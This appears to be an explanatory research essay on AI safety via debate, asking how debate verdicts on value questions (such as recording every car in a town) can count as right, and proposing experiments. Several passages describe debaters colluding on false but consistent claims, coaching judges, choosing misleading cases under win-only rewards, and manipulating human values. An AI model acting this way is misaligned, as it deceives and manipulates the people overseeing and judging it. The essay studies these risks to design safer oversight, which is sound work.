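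Even if people judge every part correctly, they may combine the parts badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest an AI system is safe. Together the papers look like strong evidence, but if they share an unnoticed assumption, the risk is much higher than it appears.

The same thing could happen with five forecasts of the city's traffic. Suppose each triples the odds that traffic will fall. If the forecasts are independent, a judge who starts at 50% should multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and end up more than 99% confident. If all five come from the same computer model and the same data, they may be worth no more than one, in which case the judge should stop at 75%. A judge who missed the connection would be far too confident, even if every forecast was reported accurately and every individual judgement was sound.

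Bob could tell the judge that the forecasts share a model, and the judge could check this. The judge would find it harder to decide how much to discount them, because forecasts that share a model may still differ in other ways. Some connections are even harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them depend on each other.

Ordinary debate doesn't solve this problem, because it treats the parts as steps in a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step is true. It has no satisfactory way of combining probabilities that depend on one another. People could instead rely on a few key studies, but they would have to trust whoever selected them. Bowkis and colleagues propose developing new protocols and testing them on tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't. For the congestion charge, such tests would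 show whether debate helps people combine traffic forecasts, but not whether it helps them weigh the results.

### Can a value judgement be wrong?

The assumption about ε makes sense for a question such as when the charge begins, because H can give the wrong time. But a debate could instead end on whether it is acceptable for 2,500 poorer commuters to lose $2,000 a year each so that everyone else gains $12 million. If the judge says yes, researchers would need to say what the answer should have been before they could count it as right or wrong.

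UK AISI's agenda on human error lists "moral blind spots" among the causes of systematic error, but avoids this problem by assuming that quality is knowable in theory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* covers AI research and development, and says moral and emotional bias is likely to be less common there than elsewhere. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cautions that its results may not extend to tasks involving value judgements.

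Some value judgements are mistaken by the judge's own standards. A judge might accept the charge when the amount is given as $2,000 a year but reject it when the same amount is given as $8 a day for 250 days. If 20% of people changed their answer between the two versions, at least one of each person's two answers would be wrong, so at least 10% of all answers would be wrong. Researchers could measure this minimum error rate without deciding which answer was correct.

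However, this gives only a minimum error rate, and Hilton and Irving's protocol needs a maximum. People who answer consistently may still be wrong, for example because they have never thought about what losing $2,000 would mean for a family on a low income. Whether that counts as an error depends on what would make a value judgement right, and people disagree about that too.

Disagreement between judges raises a separate problem. Suppose 60% of residents find the commuters' loss acceptable and 40% don't. In Hilton and Irving's model, this looks the same as a single unreliable judge who says yes 60% of the time. If the question were what time the charge starts, it would be reasonable to ask more people, take the majority answer and treat the rest as noise. If the protocol did the same with the commuters' loss, it would record the values of 40% of residents as mistakes.

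## What would it mean to win rightly when no answer can be checked?

Suppose 100 judges hear two AI systems debate whether a town should record the movements of every car if this would prevent one road death a year. Both debaters accept that figure, so the judges only have to decide whether saving one life a year justifies the loss of privacy. Debater A argues that it does, and debater B that it doesn't. Before the debate, 70 judges agree with A and 30 with B. By the end, 12 judges have switched from A to B and 7 from B to A.

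Who won depends on how the organisers count:

| Scoring rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vote | 65 | 35 | A |
| Net change | −5 | +5 | B |
| Share of opponents converted | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 of 70 (17%) | A |

The final vote and the net change also favored opposite sides in Project Debater's preschool debate. None of the three scoring rules shows whether the winner deserved to win, but the choice of rule affects what debaters learn in training, where the verdict is the reward.

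### What each scoring rule rewards

The final vote favours whichever answer was popular to begin with. To reach a majority, B would have to win over 21 of A's 70 supporters without losing any of its own. Debaters who could choose sides would both defend recording the cars.

Scoring by net change effectively gives B a head start of 40 votes, the size of A's initial lead. A finishes 30 votes ahead, so B wins by 10. This overcorrects for A's lead because A has more supporters to lose. If each debater converted 20% of the other's supporters, A would lose 14 judges and gain 6, and B would win without having been more persuasive. Under this rule, a debater that could choose its side would learn to pick unpopular answers.

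The share of opponents converted avoids this problem. Overall, 19% of the judges changed sides. If both debaters had converted 19% of their opponents, A would have finished with about 62 votes, but it got 65. However, A's conversion rate comes from only 30 people, and people with an unpopular view may hold it more firmly than most. Luck could also explain the result. If each of the 19 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time.

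Rewarding only wins causes a further problem, which Irving and colleagues compare to a game of Go. A player who is behind has a reason to take risks, because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Suppose B can make an honest case that is sure to get 35 of 100 votes, or a misleading case with a 10% chance of getting 55 and a 90% chance of getting 25. If only winning counts, the misleading case is better, because the honest one never wins. If the reward is the margin of votes, the honest case is better, because it scores −30 while the misleading one averages −44. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores as a possible remedy, although a single judge would then have to report more than who won.

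These adjustments can make a contest fairer, but they can't show which answer should win. Even in the Bayesian model, the factor by which a debate changes a judge's odds would only measure how strongly the debate swayed people. Calling a win right or wrong requires a standard other than the count.

### Moral truth

Moral realists believe some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In their view, the question about recording cars can have a right answer, just as a question about crash figures can, and the debater who defends it should win. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Some think moral claims express attitudes instead of describing anything. Others think moral claims are descriptions, but that all of them are false.

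Nobody has an answer key for the realist's standard, but researchers could test debate against it on questions where nearly everyone agrees. They could describe an invented society with a practice that resembles debt bondage in every morally relevant way, and have one AI debater defend it. The practice would need to be unfamiliar, because judges already know which answer is acceptable in a debate about slavery. If judges approved of the practice more often after the debate than after reading a plain description, realists would have good reason to distrust the procedure.

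However, this test relies on widely shared moral beliefs, which could be wrong. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that makes them unreliable. For example, a tendency to favour relatives over strangers would have helped our ancestors' genes spread whether or not relatives really matter more. All 100 judges could have inherited the same mistake, so polling more people wouldn't reveal it. Dale and Saad argue that, on a wide range of views about ethics, anyone trying to align AI has to address these arguments.

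A realist can reply that people have argued their way out of some inherited attitudes, such as hostility to foreigners, and that a truth can exist even if nobody can verify it. That may be right, but it gives an AI developer nothing to compare verdicts with. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* leaves open whether any actions are objectively good, but says that either way, this kind of good is "not yet available as a target for AI training".

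### What the judge would think after reflection

Irving and Askell aim for something closer to what people want. They define human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. They think immediate answers need correcting because people are biased, lack specialist knowledge and can think only for a limited time. Asking someone which of two options they prefer may therefore be less informative than asking which they prefer after hearing a particular argument. Debate is one way to find arguments worth presenting.

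Irving and Askell define the corrected answer as the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, had learned to avoid their own biases and could think for as long as they liked. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

Rawls described a process in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. For example, a judge might think that, to save a life, a town may record cars but may not open letters. Both judgements fit the principle that a town may record anything a passer-by could see. But that principle would also let the town list everyone who walks into an abortion clinic, which the judge finds unacceptable. The judge then has to change the principle or accept the list, and may end up thinking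 differently about the cars.

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposes a standard that is the same for everybody. It holds that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine the situation of everyone affected, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Irving and Askell's definition starts from a particular person, as Rawls's method does, but gives that person nearly as much knowledge as Firth's observer has.

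Researchers can't give anyone unlimited time to reflect, but they can compare a little reflection with a lot. They could ask some judges for a verdict immediately after the debate, and give others a month, further arguments from both sides and a chance to ask questions. If 65% of the first group and 64% of the second favoured recording the cars, the quick verdict would be a reasonable substitute for the slow one, but it would be a poor one if only 45% of the second group did. Irving and colleagues also suggest a simpler check, asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate. The debate isn't working if each new statement is still reversing that opinion at the end.

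The main difficulty is that full reflection may not lead to a single answer. A judge might settle on one consistent view after first hearing from a crash victim's family, but on another after first hearing about a stalker who got hold of the records. Irving and Askell cite the economist Robert Sugden's warning that a human being isn't a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. If he is right, removing a person's biases may not reveal settled preferences. Consistency also doesn't guarantee decency, since a racist's views can be consistent.

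Irving and Askell accept much of this. They say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and they expect some disagreements to survive it. They also note that some right answers depend on the community. In the trust game, an experiment where one player hands over money and another decides how much to give back, returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. Still, they argue that a debate doesn't need to assume consistent values, because a judge can follow an argument while relying partly on intuition and emotion. They admit it isn't obvious whether debate works under those conditions.

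### Why Irving and Askell wanted experiments with people

Whether people judge well enough for debate to work is an empirical question. The debates that Irving and Askell wanted to study were beyond the AI systems of 2019, so they proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. They worried that the simple tasks used in AI safety research, such as video games, would miss problems that appear only when people discuss questions of value. They also saw an advantage over most social science, which tries to describe how people normally behave. Researchers who only want good judgements can train the judges and leave out those who do badly.

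People at OpenAI tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never realised what had gone wrong. In a later debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. That debate was about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem. Nobody has proved the answer, so the "right" answer was the one both debaters believed.

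Expert opinion is a reasonable substitute for an answer key in computer science but a weaker one on value questions, because two philosophers who agree about surveillance may just have similar politics.

AI systems can now do the debating, but most of the questions about judges remain open, and UK AISI still draws research problems from Irving and Askell's 2019 paper. Selecting good judges is especially awkward when the subject is values. Excluding people who seem to reason badly about privacy, for example, might remove those who care about it most, whereas excluding people who misread graphs does little harm. Irving and Askell warn that selection could introduce this kind of bias. Researchers could look for it on factual questions by checking the remaining judges' answers, but they can't check answers to questions about values.

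### Agreement between judges who began opposed

Another possible standard is that a debater wins rightly if judges who started on opposite sides come to accept its answer. In the example, this could mean winning a majority in both starting groups:

| Judges who began with | Now favour A | Now favour B |
|---|---|---|
| A (70 judges) | 58 (83%) | 12 (17%) |
| B (30 judges) | 7 (23%) | 23 (77%) |

Neither debater wins by this standard. A would have needed to convert at least 16 of B's 30 supporters while keeping most of its own.

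Agreement of this kind would be more informative than a simple majority, because the judges' original opinions can't easily explain it. Researchers could repeat the debate with new judges and different AI models to see whether judges who start out disagreeing settle on the same answer each time. They would also need a comparison group that hears no debate, because people might come to agree just by thinking about the question for longer.

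But people may agree on an answer that burdens someone else. In 1787, delegates from northern and southern American states settled a dispute over how to allocate seats in Congress by agreeing to count three-fifths of the enslaved population. No enslaved person had a vote on it. Similarly, the town's judges might all agree to record only cars from outside the town. Including outsiders on the panel would help, but someone would have to decide who is affected enough to belong there, and future residents can't take part.

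Requiring agreement also gives a stubborn group a veto. If B's supporters refuse to listen, A can't win however good its case is. And if the debaters can choose their own answers, they will look for compromises, such as deleting the records after a day, even when a compromise isn't the best answer.

### A fair procedure

When people can't agree, they may still accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. In a fair AI debate, the debaters might have equal time and ability, each side might speak first equally often, and the judges might be a representative sample of the town. A pure proceduralist would say that whoever wins such a debate has won rightly.

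David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness alone can't explain why democratic decisions have authority. If it could, a town could flip a coin instead of voting, since a coin treats every view equally. He defends "epistemic proceduralism", the view that a decision has authority if it comes from a procedure that all reasonable points of view could accept and that tends to get things right more often than chance. The decision still has authority when it is mistaken, much as a jury's verdict does.

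Estlund also denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. By that reasoning, an AI system with excellent moral judgement wouldn't be entitled to decide about the cars unless people could reasonably accept giving it that role. This is a reason to keep human judges even if AI judges turn out to be more accurate.

Researchers could test acceptance by describing the procedure to people and asking whether they accept it before they know which side it will favour, then asking again after their side has lost. If most of the 35 judges who end up opposing A still accept the procedure, it has some claim to fairness. Reliability is harder to test. Estlund lists disasters that any decent political system should avoid, including war, famine and genocide. Researchers could check whether debate steers judges away from policies that led to such disasters, but they would have to disguise the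 historical cases so that judges didn't recognise them.

But good results on famine wouldn't show that debate handles privacy well. Estlund's standard requires the procedure to beat chance at finding right answers, and nobody can measure how often it does so on a disputed value question. A pure proceduralist avoids this problem but has to accept whatever a fair procedure produces, even if it is cruel to a minority. People also disagree about what is fair. For example, sampling residents at random may stop seeming fair once someone points out that the cameras will mostly record people who drive for a living.

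### A clearer disagreement with no winner

A debate could also be worth having even if it only helps people understand why they disagree. Judges who had misunderstood their opponents' reasons would come to understand them, whether or not anyone changed sides.

This can be checked, unlike the verdict. Researchers could ask A's supporters whether they would still want to record every car if it prevented no deaths, and ask B's supporters to guess what percentage would say yes. Suppose B's supporters guess 60% before the debate and 20% after it, and the true figure is 10%. They have learned that their opponents care about safety and not about watching people. A's supporters could predict how many of B's supporters would change their minds if the town deleted all the records after a day.

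The drawback is that the town still has to decide. Irving and Askell allow for ties between debaters. They suggest that an AI system facing a question on which people disagree could choose an action that is reasonable either way, or leave the question for people to discuss further. They acknowledge that delay isn't always possible, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve left or right, but they think that for long-term safety inaction is usually available as a fallback, and hopefully safe. But inaction isn't neutral between these debaters, because if the town does nothing, B's side gets what it wanted and one more person dies on the road each year.

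Training would also be difficult without a winner. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but concluded that the debaters could collude by making statements that sound consistent but are false. Rewarding both for a clear account of the disagreement would carry a similar risk, because they could agree on a simple account that leaves out the hardest part. To keep them competing, the organisers could show each debater's account to a separate group of judges and reward the debater whose group makes better predictions. Debaters might then coach judges on the test questions, so the organisers would have to keep those questions secret.

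### Could skilled arguments change values instead of revealing them?

Most of these standards assume that a debate helps judges work out what they value, or what they ought to value. The computer scientist Wei Dai and others have argued that capable AI could instead corrupt people's values, even if nobody intends it to.

An image classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs can fail badly on an adversarial example, a picture altered slightly to cause a mistake. People's moral judgement may have a similar weakness, because it developed in a narrow range of situations. Few people have had to decide, for instance, whether they may switch off a computer game whose characters seem to be conscious, or whether saving a copy first would make a difference. Their answers to such questions may be close to random. An AI system searching for the most convincing argument could then find one that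 persuades people only because their judgement is unreliable there.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI safety research, where training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same could happen on questions of value, because a debater trained on verdicts keeps the flaws that the judge misses.

Protecting people from manipulation is probably harder than manipulating them. A developer can train an AI to persuade by measuring whether people change their minds. Training one to protect people requires distinguishing manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. People who want to keep listening because they are unsure of their values are also more exposed to manipulation than people who refuse to hear anything new.

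A philosophical reply is that the worry makes no sense if people's values are the standard. Values can be inconsistent or change over time, but they can't fail to match themselves. A judge who sincerely comes to accept surveillance simply has new values. But by the same reasoning, values produced by brainwashing would also be acceptable. One can object to brainwashing without appealing to moral truth by saying that the person would have rejected the change if they had understood how it came about.

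Others have more confidence in human reasoning. People can notice when an argument reaches a strange conclusion, and explicit reasoning has worked well in settings very different from those in which humans evolved. A strong gut feeling that killing is wrong can also stop someone from acting on a grand theory that demands it. But cults, which recruit people without help from AI, show that reasoning and gut feeling can both fail at once.

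Irving and colleagues argue that if Alice tries to manipulate the judge in a debate, Bob can win by pointing this out, and that keeping statements short makes manipulation harder. This depends on the judge finding Bob's warning more convincing than the manipulation. The warning should work best when Alice makes a false claim that Bob can identify. It may not work when she says nothing false but describes a crash victim so vividly that the judge stops thinking about privacy.

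The most cautious approach is to have AI systems decline questions that are too far from anything people judge reliably. UK AISI's protocol for unknown human errors has a similar aim. Physicists began to find the limits of Newton's theory long before they had a replacement, and people might likewise learn where their moral judgement stops being trustworthy without knowing the right answers beyond that point. But physicists could run experiments at high speeds and small scales, and moral philosophy has no comparable way to find its limits. Developers may also lose users to competitors whose systems answer such questions.

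### Telling the two apart

If debate mostly reveals values, the verdict should depend on the judges and not much on who is arguing. Researchers could test this by having 400 people judge a debate about recording the cars between two AI models, one more persuasive than the other. The stronger model would argue for recording in front of half the judges and against it in front of the rest. If 65% favoured recording when the stronger model argued for it and 62% when it argued against, the advocate would have made little measurable difference. If the figures were 68% and 45%, the stronger model could sway a large share of people either way, and it would be hard to maintain that it was revealing what they already valued.

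After a debate has changed judges' views, researchers could tell them how the debaters chose their arguments, for example that a second AI model picked them from many drafts because they seemed most persuasive. Judges who had found a good reason should mostly keep their new view after learning this and hearing the best reply. Those who changed back would in effect be saying that they didn't endorse how they had been persuaded. It would also help to ask people beforehand what kinds of influence they are willing to accept, since an AI that had changed someone's values might also have changed their opinion of the process.

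If the stronger model can win from either side, that is good evidence against trusting the verdict, although some judges may have had no settled view for the debate to reveal. A stable verdict is weaker evidence for trusting it, because an argument that exploits a weakness everyone shares would produce the same verdict in every group, and that verdict might last for months. Tests with today's models also can't rule out manipulation by more capable ones.

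### If there is no moral truth

Without moral truth, one of these standards disappears and the others mean something different:

| Standard | If moral truths exist | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | The debater with the true answer should win | There is nothing for the verdict to match |
| Reflection | Useful if it leads people towards the truth | Judges can still aim for what they would think with more knowledge and time |
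| Agreement between opponents | Some evidence that the answer is true | A basis for living together |
| Fair procedure | Fairness, and a better chance of being right | Fairness, and avoiding harms that nearly everyone rejects |
| Clearer disagreement | A step towards the answer | Unchanged |

Reflection can still serve as a standard, but a weaker one. If two judges think for as long as they like and still disagree about the cars, a realist can say at least one is mistaken, while an anti-realist may have to say they simply value different things. Firth's version is harder to classify as realist or anti-realist because it defines what is right by the ideal observer's reaction. If all ideal observers would react the same way, that might count as a kind of moral truth. If they would react differently, the definition gives no single answer.

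Estlund's standard loses part of its support, since a procedure can't tend towards right decisions if there are none. Its defenders could replace rightness with something people already agree on, such as avoiding famine. Fairness is also a moral idea, so an anti-realist has to treat it as a commitment people share rather than a fact they have discovered. That may be enough for a town whose residents share it.

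A realist will object that if the residents' considered values were cruel, a cruel result could meet every standard except moral truth. The anti-realist can answer that believing in moral truth doesn't prevent this, because cruel people have often been sure that their moral views were true. A proceduralist can add that realists and anti-realists live in the same town and need a way to make decisions before they settle their argument.

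Developers training AI debaters also can't wait for philosophers to agree, and any reward will favour some standard. If they reward the final vote, they treat majority rule as fair, and A wins. If they require a majority of A's original supporters and a majority of B's, they treat agreement as the goal, and nobody wins. Rewarding debaters for helping judges predict one another's answers would favour clarity, but the organisers would have to ask judges for more than which side they are on.
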